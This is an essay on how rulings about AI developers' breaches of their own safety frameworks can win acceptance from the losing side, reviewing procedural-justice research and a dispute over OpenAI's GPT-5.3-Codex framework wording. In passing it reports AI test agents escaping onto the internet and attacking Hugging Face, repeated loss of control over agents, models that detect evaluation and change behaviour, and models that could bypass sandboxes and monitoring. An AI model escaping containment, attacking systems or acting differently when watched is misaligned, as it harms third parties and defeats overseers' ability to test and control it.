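# How to make rulings on AI safety violations acceptable to the losing side

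## What is being ruled on, and who can lose

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish documents, usually called safety frameworks, that set out which dangers they test for and what they will do if they find one. For some years these were only promises, but several governments now legally require companies to keep them. Someone therefore has to rule on accusations that a company has broken its own framework, and each ruling will disappoint somebody.

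In September 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, of breaking California's AI safety law at least three times that year by releasing models without risk assessments its framework calls for. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance (Nolan and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). In February the group had made a different accusation about an earlier model, and OpenAI had disputed that one too. The state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation at the time (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). No neutral body has ruled on either accusation, so outsiders have to read the documents and guess which side is right.

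### The documents and the laws behind them

A safety framework is essentially a set of if-then rules. In the ideal version described in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), a company names a measurable sign that a model has become dangerous, sets a measurable standard that its safeguards must then meet, and commits to pause development or deployment if they fall short.

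OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote with the new laws in mind, is a real example. It sorts danger into four categories: cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct the model or shut it down. For most categories it describes three tiers. In cyber offense, a Tier 1 model gives an attacker about as much help as public sources would, or assists with known methods. A Tier 3 model with the right tools can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human guidance. OpenAI promises to hold back any model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level until further safeguards bring the risk down.

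Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The best score was 34% (Anthropic), the worst 8% (Cohere) and the median 18%. The scores are low partly because those industries have had decades to learn, and they rate the companies' documents rather than their conduct. The more important finding for a ruling is that many commitments are too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company has kept them.

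Four laws now turn these documents into duties, or soon will.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, and forbids them from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow it (California Business and Professions Code, section 22757.12). According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the law covers only companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and those with annual revenue above $500 million count as large.

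New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires large developers to establish and publish safety protocols (Wiley, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). A late amendment gave it the same revenue threshold as California's law (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*).

Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, follows the Californian pattern and adds an annual independent audit from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

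The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models that pose what it calls systemic risk. Developers can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice or by other means. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), signatories must create, implement and update a framework, go ahead with a model only when they have judged its risks acceptable, and report serious incidents. They must also give the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework.

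The title of *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) sums up the thinking behind the Californian approach. The companies hold most of the technical expertise, so the state lets them design their own safety practices and gives public bodies the means to check. A developer that loses can hardly complain that someone imposed the rule on it, because it wrote the rule. *Mechanisms of Legal Effect* (Tyler and Mentovich, 2023) points out that fairness can enter at two stages, when people make a policy and when officials apply it. At the earlier stage the developer had all the say and its accusers had none, so a complainant who loses can reasonably object that the accused wrote the rule.

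Two authorities may also rule on the same commitment. OpenAI uses its framework to satisfy the Californian statute, and the same text serves as the public summary of the fuller document it owes under the European Code. A European decision-maker could therefore work from a more detailed version of the commitment than a Californian decision-maker would, and the two could disagree about whether OpenAI had kept it.

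### Three questions that are easy to run together

People who accuse a developer usually want to know whether it broke its commitments, what went wrong, and whose fault it was. These questions need different evidence, and one answer can favor the accuser while another favors the developer.

To decide whether a developer breached its framework, a decision-maker compares the framework with the company's conduct, much as an arbitrator compares a contract with a delivery record. Some commitments are easy to check, such as a commitment to publish an assessment. Others are harder. OpenAI, for instance, decides whether a model has reached a danger threshold by "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". A breach doesn't require harm, because a company can violate its framework without hurting anyone.

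Good faith may not protect a company either. The California statute excuses reasonable statements made in good faith, but only from its ban on misleading statements. The duty to comply with the framework is in a separate subdivision, which has no such exception. So a company that honestly misread its own framework might escape liability for saying it had complied but still be in breach for not complying. It is uncertain whether a court would read the section this way. Stelling and colleagues say it is legally unclear what counts as a violation at all.

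Establishing what happened in an incident takes different work from reading the framework. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Investigators of an event like that need logs to find out how the agents got out, what they did and how long it took anyone to notice.

An incident can also fall outside the text. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face attack. According to the law firm O’Melveny, the statute's list of "critical safety incidents" includes the theft or alteration of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) where this leads to death or injury. It also includes harm from a catastrophic risk, which Nolan gives as an incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion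 in property damage. An intrusion that injures nobody can therefore do a great deal of damage without meeting either threshold.

Fault depends on the facts of the incident, but the facts alone don't settle it. California sued OpenAI over the attack in November 2026 under the state's unfair-competition and nuisance statutes. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accepts that autonomous agents carried out the attack, but argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The allegation that OpenAI ignored its own internal policies is only one part of the case. A court could find OpenAI at fault without finding that it had violated its published framework, or could find a violation that had nothing to do with the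 attack.

Keeping the three questions apart matters for acceptance because the loser on one will often hear a verdict on all three. Suppose a panel finds that a developer left out a required assessment. The developer's engineers, who may have tested the model carefully, read in the press that a panel has found their company unsafe. If the panel instead clears the developer because the framework never promised the assessment, the complainant hears that the model is safe, which the panel did not find and perhaps never considered. In both cases the losing side has good reason to resent the ruling, and a clearer statement of the question would have removed that reason.

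### Who can lose, and what they can hold back

A ruling on AI safety depends much more than an ordinary debt judgment on things a bailiff cannot seize. In a debt case, the loser's opinion of the judgment hardly matters, because a bailiff can collect the money anyway.

A developer that loses a ruling can refuse to comply or withhold information. Withheld information is harder to make up for, because the company has most of it. California's lawyers allege that OpenAI answered their subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. They say it refused to give details of every incident it knew of, even though it had admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This is one side's account and no court has decided the case, but it gives a fair idea of how little a determined developer might hand over before being forced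 to.

Unlike the losing side in most disputes, a developer can also rewrite the rule it has just lost under. SB 53 allows a company to modify its framework if it publishes the new version, with a justification, within 30 days of any material change. After a ruling on a demanding commitment, the company could comply and then delete the commitment. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had already weakened their frameworks without a clear justification, though no ruling had prompted them. A developer that thinks it lost unfairly has a stronger motive to do the same, and competitors that see the ruling have a motive to promise less from the start.

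Complainants have no models to withdraw and no secrets to keep, but they and the public can refuse to believe the ruling. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, makes a comparison with social media. The platforms gave people far more reach, yet the public came to doubt that a handful of firms had any right to set the rules of online speech. The firms then faced the prospect of losing users and of much heavier regulation. A developer that wins before a body nobody trusts may gain very little from the ruling, and the next employee to notice a breach may go to a newspaper instead.

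People tend to forget that the regulator can lose too. When a court throws out an agency's case, the agency will normally obey, but much of supervision consists of voluntary help that no court can order. In Europe, for example, enforcement began a year after the rules took effect, which gave providers time to work out with the AI Office what the standards required of them. An agency that believes a tribunal got things badly wrong can stop offering that help and turn every query into a formal demand. It can also look for another statute to use against the provider, and California's use of unfair-competition and nuisance law suggests there will usually be one.

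### What counts as a fair procedure

Accepting a ruling means complying with it and no longer contesting it, even if the loser still disagrees. Psychologists who study why people accept rulings have paid particular attention to procedural justice, which is the fairness of how a decision is made rather than of its result. For example, a student can think her grade is wrong but that the grading was fair. Tyler and Mentovich define the field as the study of people's subjective evaluations of procedures, so its researchers measure whether people think they had a fair hearing, not whether they actually had one.

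Two lists of what people look for have shaped most of this research. The psychologist Gerald Leventhal proposed six criteria in 1980, and Tom Tyler, of Yale Law School, uses four elements. Voice is the chance to put one's case to the decision-maker before the decision. Neutrality means deciding by consistent rules and facts, without bias or a stake in the result. Respect covers courtesy and regard for people's rights. People see trustworthy motives in a decision-maker who sincerely considers their concerns. The two lists partly overlap.

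| Leventhal's criterion | What it asks of the decision-maker | Nearest of Tyler's elements |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Apply the same rules to everyone, and over time | Neutrality |
| Absence of bias | Keep self-interest and prejudice out | Neutrality |
| Accuracy | Rely on good information | Neutrality |
| Correctability | Keep a way to change a wrong decision | None |
| Representation | Take in the concerns of the people affected | Voice |
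| Ethicality | Stay within ordinary moral standards, for example by not deceiving anyone | Respect, in part |

Tyler's list is stronger on how officials treat people. Its criteria of respect and trustworthy motives concern how people experience the decision-maker, which Tyler and Mentovich report matters as much as the quality of the decision-making. These criteria take some effort to apply to a company, which has no feelings of its own. But its engineers sit through the interviews and its executives decide whether to appeal, and they can tell whether an investigator has listened.

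Correctability, which has no counterpart among Tyler's four, matters more than usual in AI. Suppose a panel rules in March that a model was below a danger threshold, and in September someone finds a better way of drawing out the model's capabilities, which shows it was above the threshold. The ruling was wrong, even though it was sound on the evidence available in March. OpenAI allows for the same problem in its own framework by treating a one-time test as a lower bound on what a model may turn out to be capable of. A decision-maker who cannot reopen a case would be claiming more certainty than the developer does.

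A hearing gives the developer and the complainant a voice, but it may leave others affected by the ruling without representation. Hugging Face, or the users of a model that someone says is unsafe, may be neither developer nor complainant.

### Felt legitimacy and deserved legitimacy

Procedural justice is supposed to lead to acceptance largely through legitimacy, a word with two meanings that are easy to confuse. Tyler and Mentovich, following the sociologist Max Weber, use it to mean the quality that makes people feel obliged to accept an authority's directives. Abiri similarly means a widespread belief, among those subject to power, that it is exercised rightfully. He distinguishes this from performance, since a system can work well while the people under it reject its authority. Legitimacy in this sense is something people feel, and researchers can measure it with a questionnaire.

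A survey can't establish whether a ruling deserves acceptance. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, takes from political theory the moral standard that an authority must be able to justify its decisions by reasons that the people bound by them could reasonably accept. People can hate a ruling that meets this standard. It is more worrying when they accept one that fails it. Suppose a developer pays for its own review panel, which hears complainants courteously for two days, explains itself at length and finds for the developer every time. If the complainants went home content, the procedure would look successful in a survey.

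Abiri sees a milder form of this in Meta's Oversight Board, the court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about what people may post. He thinks such a board can make the company's use of its power less arbitrary but can't explain why the company should have that power. A safety panel that a developer set up for itself would have the same limit, however well it behaved.

Rost's ratings of existing arrangements suggest what it takes in practice to deserve acceptance, though they are one analyst's judgments, which he presents as hypotheses. He rates the legitimacy of American courts' use of COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, as "strained". When the Wisconsin Supreme Court reviewed it, trade secrecy kept the judges from verifying the method. They let courts keep using it, but required written warnings about its limitations and forbade judges to let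 it determine a sentence. He rates the US drug regulator's approval of AI medical devices as "adequate", because any qualified person can review the evidence of safety.

Openness would fix much of the trouble with COMPAS, a fairly simple statistical program. The most capable AI models are a harder case because some can detect that they are being evaluated and change their behaviour. A panel could publish every test result for such a model and give sincere, clear reasons for its ruling, and those reasons could still be wrong without anyone in the room being able to tell.

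## How much acceptance a fair procedure can win

The best evidence that a fair hearing persuades the losing side to accept a ruling comes from American lawsuits. Federal courts sent some claims over injuries and broken contracts to an arbitrator before trial. The arbitrator heard both sides and decided on an award, which either side could reject and go to trial. Researchers could therefore see whether losers accepted the award, which is more reliable than asking them what they would do.

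### Litigants who could say no

Lind, Kulik and colleagues (1993), in *Individual and Corporate Dispute Resolution*, found that litigants' ratings of how fair the arbitration was predicted their choice to accept or reject the award better than the award itself did, whether the researchers measured the award objectively or by the litigants' own opinion of it. For cases pooled from federal courts in nine states, MacCoun (2005), in *Voice, Control, and Belonging*, reports path coefficients of .47 for perceived fairness and .20 for the size of the award. This means that a litigant who rated the procedure one standard deviation fairer was nearly half a standard deviation more inclined to accept, while a difference of one standard deviation in the size of the award shifted acceptance by a fifth of a standard deviation.

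Some of these litigants were companies. When Lind and colleagues analyzed corporate and individual decision-makers separately, both groups relied heavily on their sense of fairness. This partly addresses the doubt about whether the psychology of individuals applies to a developer.

Few litigants know what their case is worth, but most can tell whether the arbitrator read the papers and let them finish speaking, so they use that treatment to judge whether the ruling was fair. Researchers call this a fairness heuristic. A developer's managers may be in a similar position when a panel rules that a model crossed a danger threshold, because the company's own framework may leave that question to judgment.

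Litigants value hearings so much that offering them can add to a tribunal's work. In the 1980s New Jersey sent motor-accident claims worth up to $15,000 to non-binding arbitration to reduce the load on its courts. MacCoun, who helped to evaluate the program, reports that cases took longer to finish. Few had been going to trial, and the new hearings mostly replaced private settlements, whose share fell from 92% to 45%. Both plaintiffs and defendants told the evaluators that telling their side mattered more than winning. A body that offers hearings on safety frameworks should expect to hear disputes that a developer and its critics would otherwise have dropped or settled.

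Lawyers would represent the developer, and the lawyers in New Jersey, like their clients, gave more weight to the quality of treatment than to the money. Litigants in very high-stakes federal arbitration also judged fairness much as people with small claims did. Tax audits are a partial exception, since the taxpayers' professional representatives responded to the result more than the taxpayers did. All of these disputes were about money, though, and it is hard to extrapolate from them to a safety ruling that could keep a company's main product off the market.

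The arbitration figures are also correlations. Lind and colleagues did not control how good a hearing each litigant got, and a litigant who is happy with an award may remember the arbitrator more kindly. MacCoun acknowledges that field studies like these leave causes uncertain, and he relies on laboratory experiments, in which researchers control the procedure, for evidence of causation.

### Why procedure matters most to losers

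People seem to care more about whether a procedure was fair when the decision goes against them. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions*, found this pattern when they reviewed results from 45 separate samples of people reacting to layoffs, pay freezes, drug tests, exam results and arbitration awards. The worst reactions came from people who got a bad result from an unfair procedure.

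In one experiment in the review, the psychologist Jerald Greenberg paid people for a clerical task and underpaid some of them. He varied how soundly the experimenter worked out the pay and how considerately he explained it, then measured how much money people stole. Those who stole most had received unfair pay from an unfair procedure.

Another study followed 106 researchers who had submitted articles to a psychology journal. The quality of the editor's explanation affected how fair the result seemed, and it mattered more to rejected authors than to those invited to revise. Like a developer that loses a ruling, rejected authors believe they know their own work better than the person judging it.

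Brockner and Wiesenfeld compare several explanations, and two of them fit a developer well. In Robert Folger's referent cognitions theory, people resent a bad result when they can easily imagine that a proper procedure would have produced a better one. If a panel refused to look at the test logs, the developer's engineers can tell themselves that the logs would have cleared them. That is harder to believe if the panel spent three days on the logs. The other explanation is self-interest. People tolerate a loss today if they expect to do better over the long run, and a fair procedure gives them a reason to expect it. This should matter somewhat to a company that will face the same panel every time it releases a model.

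The review is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. Brockner and Wiesenfeld decided against a meta-analysis, which would have combined the studies into one estimate, because the studies measured such different reactions. Their main table covers studies with at least one significant result, and some of those results were weak. In a study of workers disciplined by their supervisors, only five of 18 possible interactions were significant. The review also lists several studies that didn't find the pattern.

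They note, however, that losing tends to hurt people's opinion of themselves more when the procedure is fair. *High procedural fairness*, a later paper on the same puzzle, describes how fairness protects people's support for the system after a bad result but also ties their opinion of themselves more closely to that result. An engineering team that loses after a scrupulous hearing can't blame a rigged process, so it has to consider that it did the work badly. It may respect the panel and still be demoralized.

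### From a real procedure to acceptance

The studies so far mostly measured how fair people thought a procedure was, but a designer can only change the procedure itself and hope that people notice the change and care about it.

For *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (2016), Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues surveyed 500 journal articles on procedural fairness and found that only 52 reported experiments in which researchers changed the actual procedure. Three of those looked specifically at whether people accepted the decision. So they ran 27 experiments in Sweden and fitted them all to one causal model.

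The model has four parts, connected by five paths. The parts are the actual procedure (such as a referendum or a decision by officials), perceived fairness, outcome favourability and acceptance. Outcome favourability is how far the decision gives people what they wanted, for selfish or unselfish reasons. The researchers measured acceptance by asking people how willing they were to accept and comply with the decision.

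In one of the experiments, researchers asked 312 adults, recruited among travelers at Gothenburg's main station, to imagine that their municipality was deciding whether to ban religious symbols in schools. Participants first said which outcome they preferred. They then read that either a referendum or expert administrators had made the decision, and they learned whether the ban had been adopted.

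| Path | What it links | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A | Actual procedure to perceived fairness | 0.285 |
| B | Perceived fairness to acceptance | 0.378 |
| C | Outcome to perceived fairness | 0.196 |
| D | Outcome directly to acceptance | 0.323 |
| E | Actual procedure directly to acceptance | −0.011 |

Path A means that people rated the process 0.285 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, when a referendum had made the decision. Path B means that moving from the bottom of that scale to the top raised acceptance by 0.378. A change in procedure therefore has to pass through two links, and each of them lets only part of it through:

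Effect of the procedure through fairness: A × B = 0.285 × 0.378 = 0.108

Adding the direct path E, which is indistinguishable from zero, gives a total of 0.097. The outcome has two routes as well, one through perceived fairness and one that goes straight to acceptance:

Total effect of the outcome: C × B + D = 0.196 × 0.378 + 0.323 = 0.397

Getting the preferred result thus raised acceptance about four times as much as moving the decision from officials to a popular vote, although perceived fairness was strongly linked to acceptance. To match the effect of the outcome, a procedure would have to raise perceived fairness by 1.05 (0.397 divided by path B). That is more than the entire length of the scale, so no redesign could do it.

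Path C also works against the designer. People who lose think worse of the same procedure than people who win, a pattern that appeared in 25 of the 27 experiments.

Eighteen of the experiments used imagined decisions like the one about religious symbols. In the other nine, school classes received an average of about $290 in real money and chose whether to donate it to Doctors Without Borders or spend it on a party. A simple average of the total effects that Esaiasson and colleagues publish is about 0.04 for the procedure and 0.33 for the outcome, and the procedure's total effect was statistically significant in only seven of the 27 experiments. They summarize the results by saying that the outcome counted about twice as much as the procedure, but that ratio describes the experiments in which the procedure had the largest effects. People hardly noticed some of the procedural changes, such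 as a calm public debate in place of a spiteful one, and these lower the procedure's average.

Two of the classroom experiments resemble a ruling on AI safety more closely than a referendum does. In one, experts decided what to do with the money, with or without first letting the students discuss the proposal. Discussion made the process seem fairer, by 0.166, but the total gain in acceptance was 0.015, indistinguishable from zero. With only 118 students, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

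The other experiment tested neutrality. A class voted, and the person running the vote either respected the result or forced a second vote to help the losing side. The fair version raised acceptance by 0.135, a little over half the 0.249 gained from getting the preferred result. That proportion is higher than in any of the other experiments. People seem to react more strongly to bias in the person running a procedure than to the finer points of how a decent procedure works. A designer with limited resources should probably first make sure that nobody can accuse the panel of having a stake in the result.

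The researchers then repeated the test on a better sample, 1,001 Swedish adults from a randomly recruited panel, and asked about local bans on begging, which Swedish politicians were arguing over at the time. Holding a referendum instead of leaving the matter to the local council made the process seem fairer, but its total effect on acceptance was 0.024, which is not distinguishable from zero, compared with 0.416 for the effect of the outcome.

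Most participants in these experiments were Swedish high-school students, and many of the decisions were imaginary. Almost every comparison was between two respectable procedures, so the results don't show how much acceptance a corrupt or insulting one would lose. Esaiasson and colleagues conclude only that an authority that already behaves decently can gain little acceptance for a controversial policy by improving its procedures further.

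### Litigants and onlookers

The findings of the arbitration research and the Swedish experiments conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. The .47 that Lind and colleagues found is the link from perceived fairness to acceptance (path B). Esaiasson and colleagues also found a strong path B, which in the experiment on religious symbols was larger than the direct effect of the outcome (0.378 against 0.323). The two studies use different scales, so their coefficients can't be compared with each other, but both teams found that people who think a process is fair are much more likely to accept its result. Only the Swedish team also measured how much a real change in procedure alters how fair people think it is.

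The arbitration study even contains a trace of path C. Lind and colleagues found that much or all of the influence of litigants' opinion of the award on acceptance came through their judgments of fairness. They read this as evidence that people rely on fairness when they decide whether to accept. The same correlations would appear if people who disliked their award concluded that the hearing must have been unfair, and then rejected the award. Separating the two explanations would require randomly assigning litigants to better and worse hearings and counting how many accepted the award.

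The people in the two sets of studies were also in very different positions. Litigants sit through the hearing, hear the questions, and can see whether the arbitrator is taking notes. Readers of the Swedish vignettes got only a few words about the procedure, and they had said which result they wanted before they learned who had decided. Litigants also have more reason to take guidance from the process than people with a firm opinion about begging, because litigants often don't know what the right award would be.

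Esaiasson and colleagues draw a similar distinction between decisions about one person, such as refusing a building permit, and policies that affect everybody. Most research on procedural justice is about individual decisions, and they suggest that procedure may matter less when people react collectively. But they also warn that even for individual decisions, many laboratory experiments found that the outcome had a far larger effect than the procedure. The experimenters treated that result as a check that their set-up had worked and gave it little further thought.

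As a litigant, a developer accused of a breach gives evidence, argues its case, and then decides whether to comply or fight. A careful hearing is most likely to help with the developer, and the arbitration results suggest that it could help a good deal, though probably less than .47 implies. The public is like the Swedes who read about the begging ban. Most people will learn of the ruling from a headline that gives the result and perhaps the name of the panel, and many will already have an opinion about the company. Even a hearing that impresses everyone in the room may do almost nothing to make the public accept the ruling.

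Some complainants take part in a case and others only watch. If a panel heard the Midas Project's accusations against OpenAI, the group would be a litigant, while its supporters and the users of OpenAI's models would be onlookers. A regulator that loses is in a position closest to the developer's, but the arbitration studies covered individuals and companies, so their findings may not apply to an agency that has to defend its budget and its next case.

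A single measure therefore can't show whether a ruling has succeeded. A panel could persuade a developer to comply without changing public opinion. It could also clear a developer after an exemplary hearing, satisfy the company completely, and convince nobody outside it.

### What regulated companies did

Arbitration ends with one decision, but a developer that loses a ruling has to go on obeying it, often with nobody watching. The closest evidence on this kind of continued compliance comes from Australian nursing homes. In the late 1980s the federal government took over their inspection and introduced 31 standards covering areas such as health care, privacy and safety. Makkai and Braithwaite (1996), in *Procedural Justice and Regulatory Compliance*, followed 341 homes through two inspections, mostly 18 to 20 months apart. They asked the directors how consistent, impartial and respectful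 of their rights the inspectors had been, how easily they could get a mistake corrected, and how much notice the inspectors had taken of what they said. They then tested whether homes improved if their directors thought the process had been fair.

In Makkai and Braithwaite's model of 192 nursing homes, neither the combined fairness score nor fear of punishment predicted better compliance. Homes improved more when their inspectors said they regularly praised good work. When Makkai and Braithwaite tested each part of fairness separately, only control made a difference, meaning the directors' sense that they had expressed their views and that these had influenced the inspectors.

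Fairness did affect how directors felt about the system. The combined score had a correlation of .54 with their satisfaction with the inspection program, while the ratings their homes received had almost no correlation with it. So a regulator could have run a fair process and received excellent survey marks without any improvement in the homes. Anyone who measures the success of an AI safety panel by how satisfied the parties are could likewise mistake satisfaction for better safety.

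Makkai and Braithwaite give several reasons to be careful with the result about control. Directors who argued well may have talked inspectors into better ratings, although independent inspectors agreed so closely that this seems unlikely to explain much. The directors answered the questions about control after the second inspection, so those whose homes had improved may have remembered having more influence. Makkai and Braithwaite ask for experiments to settle the direction of causation.

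The larger problem here is that few directors really lost. They agreed with the inspectors on 28.5 of the 31 standards on average, and 42% agreed with every rating. Hardly anyone appealed, which may be why nearly half the directors had no opinion on whether mistakes were easy to correct. Fairness may matter more in an industry where companies and regulators disagree about the facts.

A New Jersey inspector told the researchers that nursing homes there rarely appealed against a ban on new admissions because it ended as soon as they fixed the problem. "Because they control their destiny, they don't challenge it," the inspector said. A developer might similarly find it easier to accept a ruling that holds back a model until the developer completes a missing assessment than a fixed penalty for missing it. In the same interviews, an official of an American nursing-home association said that an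 owner who thinks a fine unfair will pay it by cutting the food budget, and then blame the regulator for what the patients go without. A developer that thought a penalty unfair could likewise pay it by cutting its safety team's budget.

Rorie, Simpson and colleagues (2018) surveyed American managers for *Examining Procedural Justice and Legitimacy in Corporate Offending and Beyond-Compliance Behavior*. They wrote to more than 7,000 people with environmental responsibilities in companies, and 717 of them, about 12% of those the letters reached, opened the online survey. The managers read short scenarios and estimated how likely they were to do what the manager in the story did. In three scenarios, the manager broke the rules by ignoring an agency's compliance order, ignoring the labeling rules for hazardous waste, or discharging a toxic substance into a waterway. In two, the manager went further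 than the law required by cutting pollution well below the limit or tightening security around toxic chemicals.

Beliefs about fair procedure mattered in only two of the five situations. Managers who thought the government should leave blameless people alone were less willing to ignore the compliance order, and managers who thought regulators should hear people's defenses were more willing to tighten security. Rorie and colleagues point out that both situations involve direct dealings with a government agency, whereas a company can mislabel waste without any official knowing. They conclude that fairness affects managers in contact with the regulator but has little effect on others.

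They arrived at this interpretation after seeing the results, and the evidence for it is weak. They tested four measures of beliefs about fairness in each of five scenarios, and two of the 20 tests were significant at a level where chance alone would produce about one. They also measured whether managers valued fair treatment in general, but they acknowledge that they didn't ask the managers whether any regulator had treated them fairly.

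Still, ignoring a compliance order is the scenario that most resembles refusing a ruling. Managers who thought people should obey a law even when they believe it is wrong, which is close to what acceptance means, were much less willing to ignore the order. Oddly, managers who agreed that people should obey a law as long as it doesn't conflict with their own sense of right were also less willing, so the answers may reflect a general respect for rules.

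In the survey, managers were also generally more willing to break the rules, or to do more than the rules required, when a supervisor asked them to. If the same is true of AI companies, a panel that persuades the engineers at a hearing will achieve little unless it also persuades the executives who instruct them.

### Losers with a moral conviction

A person who believes that a company is risking other people's lives will not treat a ruling in its favor like a disappointing arbitration award. The psychologist Linda Skitka studies people with a strong position on an issue that is bound up with their sense of who they are, which she calls a moral mandate. In *Do the Means Always Justify the Ends*, Skitka (2002) asked people for their views on abortion, civil rights and immigration, and how fair they thought the Supreme Court and state referendums were. When the court or a referendum then threatened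 their position, the strength of their conviction predicted whether they accepted the decision, but their earlier opinion of the institution's fairness did not.

People who feel morally wronged by a ruling may carry their anger beyond the case. Mullen and Nadler (2008) had participants read about a trial whose verdict supported their moral position, opposed it or had nothing to do with it. Those who read a verdict against their position were less willing to accept it than those whose side had won, and more likely to keep a pen that the researchers had lent them. Keeping a pen is a minor offence, but the result suggests that such people may become less careful about rules unrelated to the dispute.

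Developers can have convictions of this kind too. They employ people who think of themselves as the careful ones in a reckless industry, and a ruling that their company ignored a danger attacks that self-image. *When do fair procedures not matter* (Mayer, Greenbaum and colleagues, 2009) reports two studies, of 108 and 277 people, in which giving people a say did not make the procedure or the result seem fairer when the result struck at something central to their identity. According to an account of the research by Michigan Ross, the University of Michigan's business school, these people looked for a flaw in the process and doubted that the decision-maker had considered what they said. A panel can't fix that by holding a better hearing, but it can make the doubt harder to sustain by answering the loser's main arguments one by one in its written ruling.

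Researchers still disagree about how far moral conviction overrides procedure. Jaime Napier and Tom Tyler criticized the finding, and Skitka and Mullen (2008) defended their analysis in *Moral Convictions Often Override Concerns*. They concede that how fair people expect a decision to be sometimes predicts how fair they judge it afterwards, even among people with strong moral preferences, but maintain that these early opinions have surprisingly little effect on whether people accept the result. A rating of the procedure given after losing already reflects the loss, so a strong link between that rating and acceptance is weak evidence that the procedure affected acceptance.

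Esaiasson and colleagues suggest that fair procedures could still build trust in an authority over the years, even if they win little acceptance for any one decision. This is less likely among people with strong convictions. Skitka, Bauman and Mullen (2008), in *Morality and justice*, report that such people judge an authority's legitimacy afterwards partly by whether it reached what they consider the morally correct result. A century-old court can keep some of its legitimacy after a ruling they think is wrong, but a new AI safety panel has no record to offset their judgment, and its most committed critics may form their view of it from its first ruling.

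## Settling what the commitment means before anyone is accused

If the losing side can say the rule was invented after the event, it has a good reason to reject the ruling. None of the arbitration studies or Swedish experiments tested whether it matters when people learn what a rule means. The closest evidence is the classroom experiment in which forcing a second vote made students less willing to accept the result. A company that waits to say what its promise meant until it might be accused of a breach invites a similar reaction, even if it is telling the truth.

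### One row of a table

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI published the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, the safety report for a new model that writes software. The model was the first that OpenAI treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but could not rule it out because the model had passed all three of the company's cyber tests. It applied the label as a precaution.

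The label triggers duties under OpenAI's older safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which it had last revised in April 2025. A table in that document lists the capability, the harm it could cause and the safeguards for each level of danger. For High cyber capability, the table calls for strong security, protection against misuse when OpenAI deploys the model externally, and help with improving cyberdefense. It also calls for safeguards "against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment", which guard against a model acting against its developer's intentions while the company's own staff are using it widely.

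That item sets no condition on how independently the model can act. The condition appears one column to the left, among the harms, in a warning that begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". The warning is that a model that could bypass OpenAI's own sandboxes and monitoring might undermine all the company's other protections. Long-range autonomy means a model can carry out a long series of actions, enough for something like a cyberattack, without a human directing it.

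The Midas Project relied on the safeguards column. It argued that OpenAI had to put the misalignment safeguards in place because the model was High in cyber, and that the company did not appear to have done so. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him, as Nolan reported. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* and concluded that OpenAI had violated its framework.

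OpenAI read the two columns together. In the system card, it admitted that the wording "is ambiguous" and could suggest that every High cyber model needs the safeguards when staff use it internally. It said it had meant to require them only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and promised to make this clearer in later versions. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests, and that internal experts had confirmed this.

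| | Model has long-range autonomy | Model lacks long-range autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| High cyber capability | Both readings require the safeguards | The Midas Project's reading requires them; OpenAI's does not |
| Cyber capability below High | Neither reading requires them | Neither reading requires them |

The table covers only the cyber row of the framework. The two readings differ there only for models with High cyber capability but without long-range autonomy, and OpenAI says GPT-5.3-Codex is such a model. The choice of reading matters a good deal in this case because OpenAI acknowledged that its existing monitoring of internal use would not have been adequate. That monitoring reviewed the model's activity after the fact, so it could not have stopped harm as it happened.

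The Midas Project could also win without persuading anyone about the wording, by showing that the model did have long-range autonomy. It pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The system card contains some supporting evidence. OpenAI admits there that it lacks robust tests for long-range autonomy, and reports that a US government testing center saw the model still producing new results after tens of hours of analysis. Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI should have been as cautious about autonomy as it was about cyber capability, and assumed the model had any capability it could not rule out. His argument concerns who bears the burden of proof when nobody can measure a capability. A panel should at least state whether it is ruling on the words or on the model, since a ruling on the words will govern every later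 release.

### What the rest of the framework supports

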